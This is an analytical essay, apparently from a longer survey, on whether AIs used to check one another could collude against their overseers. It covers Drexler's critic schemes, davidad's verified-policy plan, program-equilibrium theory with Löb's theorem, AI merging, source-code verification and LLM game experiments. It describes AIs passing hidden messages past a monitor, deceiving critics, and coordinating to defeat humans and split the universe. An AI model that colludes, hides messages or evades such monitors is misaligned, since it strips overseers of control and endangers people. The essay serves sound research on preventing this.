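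Drexler also pointed out that people who want to align a single superintelligence (give it goals compatible with human ones) intend to trust one system completely, which he considers strictly riskier than anything he has proposed. He thinks work on making each system trustworthy complements his own, because partial success with individual systems would make a group of them safer.

### Twenty superintelligences and a theorem

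Yudkowsky answered the 2022 post by restating the argument against it. He wrote that it takes a certain hubris to imagine getting twenty entities much smarter than people to betray one another when they can all do better by cooperating. He thought their strategy would be understandable. Each could simulate a range of minds the others might have, estimate how far they would cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

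AIs that reason this way do not defect at random. If all twenty make similar estimates and reach similar conclusions, their situation is close to the one in the column of Table 7 where everyone makes the same decision. However, Yudkowsky assumes that all twenty would gain by cooperating and could estimate well what the others would do. Drexler's conditions are meant to prevent both. A critic whose goal is to expose the proposer's mistakes gains less from a joint lie, and a critic that knows almost nothing about the others has to guess what they will do.

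Drexler did not think Yudkowsky had given an argument against his proposal. He wrote that dismissing promising approaches requires "something like a theorem", not general remarks about smart entities. He had found support in a 2015 post by Christiano, who thought the case for robust collusion relied on many unstated assumptions that nobody had set out for others to assess. Drexler said in 2022 that he still hadn't seen anyone do so.

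He described himself as claiming only that at least one practical arrangement of AIs resists collusion. An example of an arrangement that fails therefore doesn't refute his claim, whereas anyone who says that superintelligent AIs will inevitably collude has to rule out every arrangement. Jermyn found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing which approaches to pursue need to know how likely each is to work.

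Yudkowsky replied that nobody would see a formal proof. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would defect, though he doubted that its defection would help people. There is also a possible set in which all twenty share humane values and cooperate with people. He was concerned with which minds developers could produce with current training methods before it was too late. He called the results of those methods "giant inscrutable matrices".

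Under this reply, Drexler's existence claim stands and the dispute is about probabilities, which neither of them calculated. Drexler's demand for a theorem is fair to anyone who says collusion is inevitable, but too strict for someone who says only that it is likely enough to make his scheme a bad bet. In a footnote to his statement that designers can make collusion difficult or effectively impossible, Drexler noted that a claim can deserve great confidence even if it can't be formally proved. His opponents could say the same of their claim. He might answer that studying an approach needs less justification than abandoning it, which is true of research but not of deploying superintelligent AIs.

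They also disagreed about what the twenty entities would be. Drexler objected to the word "superintelligences" because it suggests minds with aims of their own. The language models of 2022 had learned to predict text and could imitate people with all sorts of goals, but he did not think this gave the models any goals. Critics without goals might have nothing to gain by colluding. By 2023 he had qualified the point, noting that a language model can readily play the part of an AI that pursues goals, and that by playing the part it becomes one.

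### Weak systems and suspicious ones

Yudkowsky was willing to believe that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. An arrangement that works only while the AIs are too weak to do much would delay the danger very little.

Drexler called this the key question. He thought that the systems Yudkowsky described as weak could still excel at engineering, strategic planning and simulated attacks, as long as each task had limits on time and resources. People could use them to prepare defences before any hostile superintelligence existed. The defenders could gather as many physical resources as they liked and restrict what a future enemy could obtain. Stronger systems could then "plan whatever they want, but with limited effect".

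Such a plan depends on timing and politics. One reader accepted that such systems could do enough, but doubted that careful developers could find them before less careful ones built a single, more general system. He thought the careful approach might need a hundred times the resources going into general systems. Drexler's defenders also have to persuade governments to build expensive protection against something that has not happened yet. Drexler's reply gives people a use for AIs that don't collude, but it does not show that those AIs would be ready in time.

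Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that looks for deception in other AIs has to understand minds, adversaries and deception, which is also what it needs in order to deceive. He thought people would be much safer, though probably still doomed, with one AI that thought only about nanotechnology and never about its programmers, AI design or other minds. If it began to think about those things, an alarm would go off and people would shut down the whole line of research. If they only interrupted that train of thought and carried on, he expected that the twentieth such thought would escape detection.

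Many of the AI critics in Drexler's proposal would not need much understanding of deception. An AI that checks the stresses in a bridge can find a fault without considering the bridge designer's motives. Critics that look for hidden messages or false testimony do need that understanding, and developers would rely on them if the proposing AI might be lying. A model trained on a large part of human writing has been trained on many accounts of lying, so Yudkowsky's narrow AI would need different training from the language models that developers were building when he wrote.

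Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, thought that AIs policing one another would also need interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, just as people would. A very capable deceiver might show no sign of deception in its behaviour, even to an equally capable observer. Drexler agreed with most of this and added that AIs with separate roles have to exchange information, which people can examine, though training the AIs not to hide messages in it might be difficult.

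### Two players or a large ensemble

David Dalrymple (known as davidad) took a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft from late 2022, he found Drexler's arguments convincing but thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and a large ensemble of AIs. He sided with Yudkowsky on unconstrained two-player games, such as a debate between two AIs, where he thought the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the AIs become more superintelligent.

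The 5% calculation supports the same conclusion, since two participants collude 90% of the time and a hundred almost never do. But a hundred AIs that reason alike are no better than two, which is why davidad asks for careful design as well as large numbers. He did not say how large an ensemble would have to be or how he had weighed the two arguments, so his view is best read as an informed judgement by someone whose safety plan depended on the answer.

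His plan makes collusion matter less by giving the AIs less to collude about. People and AIs would first build a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world and state precisely what must not happen. People would review and understand the model. AIs would then search for a policy (a rule for how to act), and a separate program would check a proof that the policy stayed within the limits. For example, a policy for running a power grid would need a proof that it kept the hospitals supplied under every condition the model allowed.

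In this search, davidad relied on methods in which guesses affect how fast the search runs but not whether its result is correct. One is branch and bound, which divides the possibilities into groups and discards a group once it has proved that nothing in it can beat the best option found so far. An AI can suggest which group to examine first. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it can't make the program accept a false proof. Two AIs making suggestions could still agree to waste time, but davidad thought this a rather ineffectual way to coordinate or seek power.

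The protection depends on how well the mathematical model describes the world. If the model leaves out how a heatwave weakens power lines, a policy can satisfy the proof and still cut off power to the hospitals. AIs that helped write the model could collude to leave out that fact, so the risk of collusion moves from the search to the modelling. davidad therefore wanted people to understand every part of the model themselves. He later called the draft largely outdated and developed the approach as Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA.

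### Checks and balances with more players

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, applied the idea of checks and balances to the whole of society in its book *Gaming the Future*. The book's chapter on AI, *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, treats civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists and serves people fairly well. It favours fitting AIs into civilisation over building one AI to replace it, partly because a country might start a war if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was about to build an all-powerful AI.

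Their model is the U.S. Constitution. Its framers gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. The Foresight writers hope for a world in which no AI is more than a small part of the whole. Each would then depend on many others to reach its own goals, and would want to preserve the rules that made cooperation possible. People would not need to know whether an AI had good values, because it could gain resources only through exchanges the other side agreed to.

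The chapter's online text also contains evidence against this hope. In an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, an AI gave investment advice while knowing bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal. The researchers had told it that it could talk about the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI correctly took this as a warning about the company. The chapter also raises the concern that AIs able to make binding commitments could cooperate better with each other than with people.

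Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, centred his response to the book on this worry. He argued that the American Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. He thought AIs would have better tools for colluding. They might exchange their internal representations of an idea directly, whereas people have to put it into words, and they might agree in seconds on a contract that would take people weeks to negotiate. He expected the truth to lie between the Foresight authors' optimism and Yudkowsky's expectation that many AIs would act as one, and said he couldn't tell which was closer.

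McCluskey illustrated the danger with cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats can't influence that decision because they can't take part in the discussions. Similarly, people might do well in their dealings with individual AIs and still have no say in what the AIs arranged among themselves. He also doubted that a rule of voluntary exchange would settle the hard cases. For example, waste heat from enough computers running AIs could make the Earth difficult for people to live on, even if no AI had broken an agreement.

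McCluskey thought Drexler's approach was more promising, because it gives AIs limited and different goals in addition to setting them against each other. The narrow claim that designers can avoid collusion among oracles seemed to him true and very important. But he disagreed with Drexler about how naturally developers would adopt the safeguards. Diverse models, independent critics and restricted information all place some burden on developers. McCluskey did not think the burden prohibitive, and he expected people with experience of computer security to accept it gladly. He did not expect the typical software developer to do so unless worry about collusion was already widespread. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of superintelligent advice.

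## Could AIs verify each other's promises?

Even if two AIs could agree on a contract in seconds, each would need a reason to believe the other would keep it. People rely on courts, reputations and deposits. Two AIs that plan to deceive their operators can't take a broken promise to court, so they need another reason to trust each other. Yudkowsky expected superintelligent AIs to predict one another well enough to know who would keep a bargain. The most precise version of this idea supposes that each AI can read the other's program before acting. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1980s and proved that being able to read each other's programs can make cooperation stable in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It is much less clear whether real AIs could use the same method.

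### Programs that read each other

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses a move. Suppose each player instead submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program before it outputs "cooperate" or "defect". In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had already found a program that makes cooperation stable. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. With the payoffs in Table 1, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at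 most 1, so neither gains by switching. The two reviewing AIs in Table 1 could use this program to stay silent without a third party to enforce their deal.

CliqueBot is fragile, however. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to choose them in advance.

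Two AIs from different companies would therefore get little use from this method. Copies of one model, the systems that Drexler and Jermyn most worried about, could use the simplest program equilibrium because they start out identical. Each copy would still have to know that the other was an exact copy, and even a little further training of either one would make them different programs.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

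Barasz and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky, wanted a program that could recognise a trustworthy partner by its behaviour. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if none exists. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be coded as numbers, so proofs from these axioms can also establish facts about what programs do.

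FairBot cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will too, so no program can exploit it as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Vladimir Slepnev used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 to show that they cooperate.

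Write □P for the statement "there is a proof of P", and ⊢ P for "Peano Arithmetic proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if a system of axioms can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true," then it can prove P itself. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove that conditional for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for the statements it can already prove.

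Take two FairBots, which may be written quite differently. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof has five steps.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □A → B. FairBot 1 works the same way, so □B → A. Peano Arithmetic can prove both facts from the programs' text.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B). If both statements have proofs, both are true.
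3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B). If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
5. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. Therefore ⊢ (A and B).

Each FairBot can find this proof, so both cooperate. This is also a program equilibrium. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, no proof of its cooperation exists, so FairBot will defect and the player will get 1 instead of 3.

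The result depends on what FairBot does when it finds no proof. Consider a program that sounds more trusting because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, because the same five steps work with "defects" in place of "cooperates". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also settled an open problem by showing that when this program meets a version of FairBot, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. So two AIs that could read each other perfectly, and would both gain from a pact, might still fail to make one because of a detail in how they decide.

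### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste, since FairBot could defect and get 5 instead of 3. They designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot.

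Table 8. What each program does when it meets another (C for cooperate, D for defect)

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| CliqueBot | D | D | C | D | D |
| FairBot | C | D | D | C | C |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | C | C |

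PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for its second test. To prove that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, it has to show that the other won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. There is no such proof if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So the second test uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

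No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. One example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects. TrollBot therefore punishes programs that prudently defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues did not expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice.

They defended exploiting CooperateBot with the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it doesn't. The person is technically in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to return the favour. They added that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it. In a world of superintelligent AIs, humans might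 be in the virus's position. If humans could not tell whether an AI was going to betray them, their cooperation could not depend on its choice, and a PrudentBot would have no reason to cooperate with them.

FairBot and PrudentBot also don't solve the hardest part of many deals, which is deciding how to divide the gains. The prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, but two AIs dividing a solar system could agree on any number of splits. Barasz and colleagues wrote that similar programs would turn other games into bargaining problems without showing how to resolve them. They also thought three programs would have more trouble agreeing on how to divide a prize that any two of them could claim.

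### Limited time and simulation

FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop somewhere, for example after checking every proof of up to k symbols. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it follows that two FairBots with this limit cooperate if k is large enough. FairBot 1's proof doesn't have to contain the whole infinite series of claims that FairBot 2 will find a proof that FairBot 1 will find a proof, and so on, which wouldn't fit in a proof of limited length.

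The search would still take far too long if the program tried every possible text. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts that are 100 symbols long. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues proved what each of their programs would do instead of running them. They also found that some results depend on an unsolved problem. A program sometimes has to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be about as short as the proofs the search covers.

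In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a much simpler method, in which a program simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two programs that only did this would simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If the probability is 5% and the program plays a copy of itself, the chain of simulations stops after an average of 20 programs. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. An opponent that always defects averages 1.2 with the payoffs in Table 1, because it gets 5 in one game out of 20 and 1 in the rest.

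Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, studied the limits of this approach. The original program has difficulty with more than two players, and even with two it can't sustain every outcome that would be stable in principle. Cooper and colleagues designed programs that can, if all the programs have access to the same random numbers. Designers who want to prevent collusion in larger groups therefore have a reason to deny AIs shared randomness, much as Drexler would deny them a shared clock. Even without shared randomness, two players could still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

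### Trade or merge?

In *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) suggested a way for AIs to cooperate without checking each other's existing programs. Dai compared two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other side knows. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but their owners then have to watch the managers, who have interests of their own. AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they owned. The new AI would have no other interests, so they would not need to watch it the way owners watch managers.

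The two AIs would need to verify only the new AI, and only while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge might instead change themselves to pursue a common goal if a trusted third party checked the changes. He thought this process might stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party.

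Suppose one AI wants telescopes and another wants forests. Each owns ten plots of desert and ten of wetland. A desert plot can hold four telescopes or one forest, and a wetland plot can hold one telescope or four forests. If each AI uses its own land, they get 50 telescopes and 50 forests. A merged AI that gives the two goals equal weight puts telescopes on all the desert and forests on all the wetland, and gets 80 of each.

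Table 9. What a merged AI builds under different weights

| Arrangement | Telescopes | Forests |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate AIs | 50 | 50 |
| Merged, between 20% and 80% weight on telescopes | 80 | 80 |
| Merged, more than 80% weight on telescopes | 100 | 0 |
| Merged, less than 20% weight on telescopes | 0 | 100 |
| Merged with equal weights, after forests become ten times easier to grow | 0 | 1,000 |

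The AIs could also reach 80 of each by swapping plots, but each would then have to make sure the other didn't later take the land back. Merging removes this problem, but a merged AI that maximizes a weighted average of the two goals can put everything into whichever is easier to achieve. In the last row of Table 9, the merged AI does exactly what its makers agreed, yet the telescope AI would have done better by staying separate. A careful AI would insist on protections, such as a minimum number of telescopes, but it would have to foresee which ones it needed.

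Verifying the new AI might not be easy either. The two AIs could choose a design that is simple to check, but if the most capable AIs are neural networks, a simple design may be too weak to protect what they own. To verify that a new network has the agreed goal, they would have to solve the same problem people face when trying to build an AI with chosen goals. Each AI would also need to know that the other had handed over everything, because a hidden copy with a small reserve of computers could break the agreement later.

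Dai returned to the idea on LessWrong in 2019, noting that people had discussed it since at least 2009. He used it to argue against Hanson's view that people should rely on law. If AIs could merge, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason to preserve laws that also protected people. He also argued that AIs unable to merge would be at a disadvantage. An AI that let people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that didn't allow this. Dai considered this a problem for people who want to build such AIs, since less cautious competitors might overtake them. But for anyone worried about collusion, the inability to merge is a reason to build them.

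Hanson found it implausible that AIs would coordinate vastly better than people. Dai quoted Hanson's remark that even agents with identical values may coordinate badly. Another reader doubted that an AI's goals would be stored in a form that could be extracted and averaged. Dai answered that two AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that represented their goals and combine the outputs, and that AIs able to do this would outcompete the rest. The same reader pointed out that an AI that broke an agreement might copy itself elsewhere and hide, while people are easier to find and punish because they have bodies.

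Others asked whether the difficulty was bargaining or enforcement. Dai imagined that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A win on nine of the sides. But if A lost the roll and nothing held it to the result, it would go to war anyway. B's chance of being conquered would then rise to 99%, so B would refuse to roll. Dai thought that most human failures to cooperate happened because deals couldn't be enforced in this way, and that merging would solve the problem because no separate party would remain to break the deal.

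### From programs to real AIs

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Their main reason was that the theorems assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

An AI that wants to deceive another has a reason to show it a false program. Readers of LessWrong discussed this after a debate between Yudkowsky and the hacker George Hotz. One pointed out that an AI could keep an unaltered copy of a well-known model in a sealed environment and have the copy answer questions about the AI's identity. He thought special hardware could solve the problem. Many phones contain a separate processor that can sign messages with a secret key that the rest of the phone can't read. A similar chip could certify which model a computer was running, but people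 or some other third party would have to supply it.

Another reader proposed a timing test. One AI writes a program that takes 10 seconds on a known chip and at least 20 seconds on any computer imitating that chip. If the other AI's reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on a real chip, with nothing in between that could have altered it. The test fails if the other side has secretly built a faster chip or one with a back door. It also shows only what one computer is doing at that moment, so an AI could pass it on one machine and prepare a betrayal on another.

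Even if the program is genuine, the other AI has to understand it. Joey Marcellino objected on LessWrong that a superintelligence's "source code" would probably be a neural network, and that proving anything about such a network might take an impractical amount of computation. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and much the same for many models. Models behave differently mostly because of their billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from these numbers that a model will keep a promise. One reader replied that superintelligences might eventually be built differently. That is possible, but the argument from source code doesn't yet apply to today's AIs.

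An AI that reveals its program also takes a risk. Anyone who has a complete copy of a neural network can run it as often as they like and look for inputs that make it give away secrets or act against its own interests. An AI might not want to give a potential enemy this opportunity, even if it intended to keep its promise.

One participant in the discussion of Hotz's debate thought AIs could avoid both problems by each writing a simple program to negotiate on its behalf. These programs would read each other's code in a sealed environment that revealed only their final agreement, so the AIs themselves could stay private and hard to understand. The participant said humans could use this method too.

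But a negotiator's promise is useful only if the AI that sent it carries out the agreement. Another reader expected each AI to send a negotiator designed to win as many concessions as possible, and then to break the deal. The negotiator might not even know its sender's true goals. The first participant agreed that the method works only if everyone expects the parties to respect the outcome. He thought AIs would have a reason to create that expectation, since they would otherwise waste resources on conflict, but this doesn't give them a way to bind themselves. If they could give the negotiators control of the resources, the agreement would bind them, much as it does in Dai's merger.

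### How well would they have to predict each other?

AIs might not need proofs if they could predict one another well. People often trust colleagues whose brains they can't read, and an AI might learn to predict another AI from experience. Suppose B always does whatever it predicts A will do, and its predictions are right with probability p. With the payoffs in Table 1, A averages 3p if it cooperates and 5 − 4p if it defects, so A does better by cooperating if p is above 5/7 (about 71%). Reaching that accuracy is much easier than finding a proof. However, A also has to believe that B will follow its prediction, since B would get more by defecting.

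Duclaux and colleagues studied how cooperation depends on the information programs have about each other, treating mutual cooperation as a model of collusion. In their experiments, two players each chose one of eight programs. Each program received a signal that made some opponents more likely than others, rather than reading its opponent's text. It cooperated if, given the signal, its opponent was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. The researchers varied this required probability, which they called caution, and the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed.

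Cooperation appeared suddenly as the signal became more informative. When programs required a probability of 80%, a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty led to defection in every equilibrium. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required a probability of only 50%, a signal that removed 14% of the uncertainty was enough, or 7% if the signal described the programs' text rather than their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed a signal that identified the other program exactly. These figures come from eight short programs and are weak evidence of how much information two language models would need about each other. They also depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears when programs have a lot of information about each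 other, but not at a single threshold.

They also proved more generally that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, B can't rely on testing A if A can recognise the tests, as a deceptive oracle might. Prediction therefore supports a pact only if a plan to betray the partner would change what the partner observes.

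Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences could model one another. More intelligence makes an AI better at predicting others, but also better at hiding its plans from them. In the 2019 discussion, one reader objected that superintelligences would be superhuman at cheating as well as at cooperating. Dai replied that they would also be superhuman at detecting cheating, so he saw no reason to think they would cheat one another more successfully than people do. If he is right, they also might not trust one another much more than people do.

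### Experiments with language models

The first practical attempts to have programs read each other went badly. In a 2013 LessWrong tournament, people submitted programs that received their opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored this code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed the comments and class names from one version of the programs, and in another also replaced nearly every other name with a meaningless string, so that the models would have to rely on the logic.

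Table 10. How often models correctly predicted a program's cooperation

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

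The best model was still wrong on 38 of the programs with scrambled names, and models did worse on programs that used random numbers. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But the programs were short, written in Python, and mostly by people not trying to mislead a reader. Reading them is much easier than predicting another language model's behavior from its weights.

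Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, using the payoffs in Table 1. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each model saw the other's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs then played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code. Some of the models were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive their opponent where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used a game in which players moved around a grid and could take each other's coins.

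Only the models told to deceive often wrote code meant to mislead the other player, and they did not score much better than their opponents. Programs read each other's code most in the first stage. After that they read it much less, and the models mostly adapted to what had happened earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models found that simple programs that returned cooperation for cooperation worked almost as well as anything else. So even with perfect access to each other's code, the models came to rely on repeated interaction, which people have long used to sustain cooperation.

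Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found that the ability to read code did not guarantee cooperation. They calculated which type of model would spread if successful types became more common. In the coin game, models that only maximised their payoff replaced the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest models was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Glass replaced the programs with short written descriptions of strategies. In each round, one player decides whether to share a sum of money equally with another or keep it all, and the second player has no say. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' descriptions and decides what the first player would do. This is closer to how AIs might judge each other in practice, because it relies on a summary of behaviour instead of a proof. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with those that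 would share with it. A strategy that always kept the money came last, because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. The generous strategy came second to last, because four of the nine kept all the money when paired with it. However, the language model sometimes misread a cooperative strategy.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested an even weaker kind of knowledge by giving language models a score for how similar the other player was to them, without showing them its code. A high score could lead to cooperation, though models differed greatly in how they used it. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. This tendency could help different models collude, but it also makes them easy to fool, because a model that trusts anything that reasons like itself would also trust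 an impostor.

Models can also avoid the need for trust by making contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiate agreements before a trading game begins. Some become code that the game enforces automatically, while others stay in ordinary language and a judge interprets them. Both methods need someone to run the game and enforce the result, and people could refuse to do this for a pact against themselves.

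### Could people use the same tools?

If an AI can prove to another AI that it will keep a promise, it may be able to prove this to people too. Checking a proof doesn't require great intelligence, even when finding it does. Duclaux and colleagues had language models write most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal mathematics behind their results. They did not have to trust the models, because a small program called the Lean kernel checked every theorem. They still had to make sure that the definitions meant what they intended, and they limited to ten the new definitions that everything else depended on.

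For AI safety, writing the definitions is the harder part. "This program outputs C" is easy to state exactly, but nobody has a mathematical definition of deception that covers every case, so "This AI will not help another AI to deceive us" is harder to state. Two AIs making a bargain might have an easier task if they only wanted to promise a certain number of telescopes. They would still have to prove what a neural network will do, and people who watched them learn to do this could adopt the method.

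People also have to make promises to AIs. FairBot cooperates only with a partner whose cooperation it can prove, and nobody can prove what a person will do. But people could submit a negotiator program, or put resources under the control of a program that releases them when an AI has done its part. An AI could verify either arrangement without understanding the people behind it. As with staged exchange, this works only while people still hold something the AI wants.

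People who cannot bargain might have to depend on how AIs judge each other. In Glass's tournament, one strategy, the protector, shared only with players that would share with an unconditionally generous player. A player gains much less by taking from a generous player than it loses when a protector refuses to share with it. With the sums Glass used, exploiting generous players is worthwhile only if there are more than about five of them for every protector. If a few AIs with such a rule were influential enough, it could be in other AIs' interest to treat people well, but someone would have to build the AIs that follow the rule.

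In other respects people start with an advantage. A company that trains a model already has its weights and knows they are genuine. It can rerun the model in the way Drexler suggested and examine what happens inside it. Another AI can do these things only if someone gives it a copy. Duclaux and colleagues treat what each AI can learn about the others as a design choice. A company could therefore let its auditors examine a model closely while telling other AIs as little as possible about it.

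This advantage shrinks if people can't interpret what they see. A human auditor might learn very little from a superintelligence's weights, even if another superintelligence could learn a great deal from them. People would then need AIs to examine the model for them, and that access could let those AIs trust the model enough to make a deal with it.

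## Can opposed incentives keep AIs apart? Debate and AI monitors

People who rely on some AIs to examine others could try to give the examiners a reason to find fault. Two AIs will make a deal only if both expect to gain from it. In a two-player constant-sum game they can't both gain, because the total payoff is fixed and one player can gain only if the other loses. Even if the AIs could read each other's code, they would have nothing to agree on. The designer has to make sure that the AIs really are playing such a game.

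### A coin flip for the universe

In the 2022 discussion of Drexler's post, a reader asked why designers couldn't give some AIs the goal of attacking the others' work. Yudkowsky replied that if someone could make two AIs with exactly opposite goals, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. He thought this approach was dangerous and required far more control over goals than current training methods give. Another participant thought opposite goals were easy to create, since reversing a sign turns an AI that maximises paperclips into one that minimises them. This works for a goal written as a formula, but nobody knows how to find one inside a trained neural network.

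The same participant argued that AIs with unrelated goals would be opponents anyway, because if each wants to rebuild the galaxy in its own way, only one can succeed. Someone else answered with the example of two AIs that can either kill all humans and then flip a coin for the universe, or leave humans alone and risk being shut down.

Table 11. Payoffs when each AI cares only about getting the universe

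| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| They cooperate and flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Humans shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game is not constant-sum, because the total payoff falls to zero if humans shut both AIs down. Both AIs prefer the coin flip to being shut down, and each would accept even a 1% chance of winning, with a 99% chance for its rival, over no chance. In a true constant-sum game, a rival's victory would be as bad for an AI as its own would be good. If winning were worth 1 and losing −1, the coin flip would be worth 0 on average, the same as being shut down, and neither AI would have a reason to cooperate.

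The first participant objected that the case in the last row of Table 11 would hardly ever happen. He counted humanity as a third player and thought that, in the long run, exactly one of the three would control everything, and any alliance would last only until one ally could overpower the other. His opponent answered that wars destroy resources, and that an AI might prefer a certain share of the universe to a gamble for all of it. The first participant thought the losses from a war on Earth would be tiny compared with a galaxy.

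Even if he is right about that, a constant-sum game with three players doesn't stop two of them from cooperating against the third. It protects people only if the AIs have nothing to gain by taking from them. Suppose each player has a one in three chance of winning. If the two AIs first defeat the humans together and then fight each other on equal terms, each raises its chance to one in two. Their fight comes too late to help the humans. Humans could also ally with one of the AIs, as in the earlier coalition example, but the fixed total doesn't make that alliance any more likely.

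### The rules of debate

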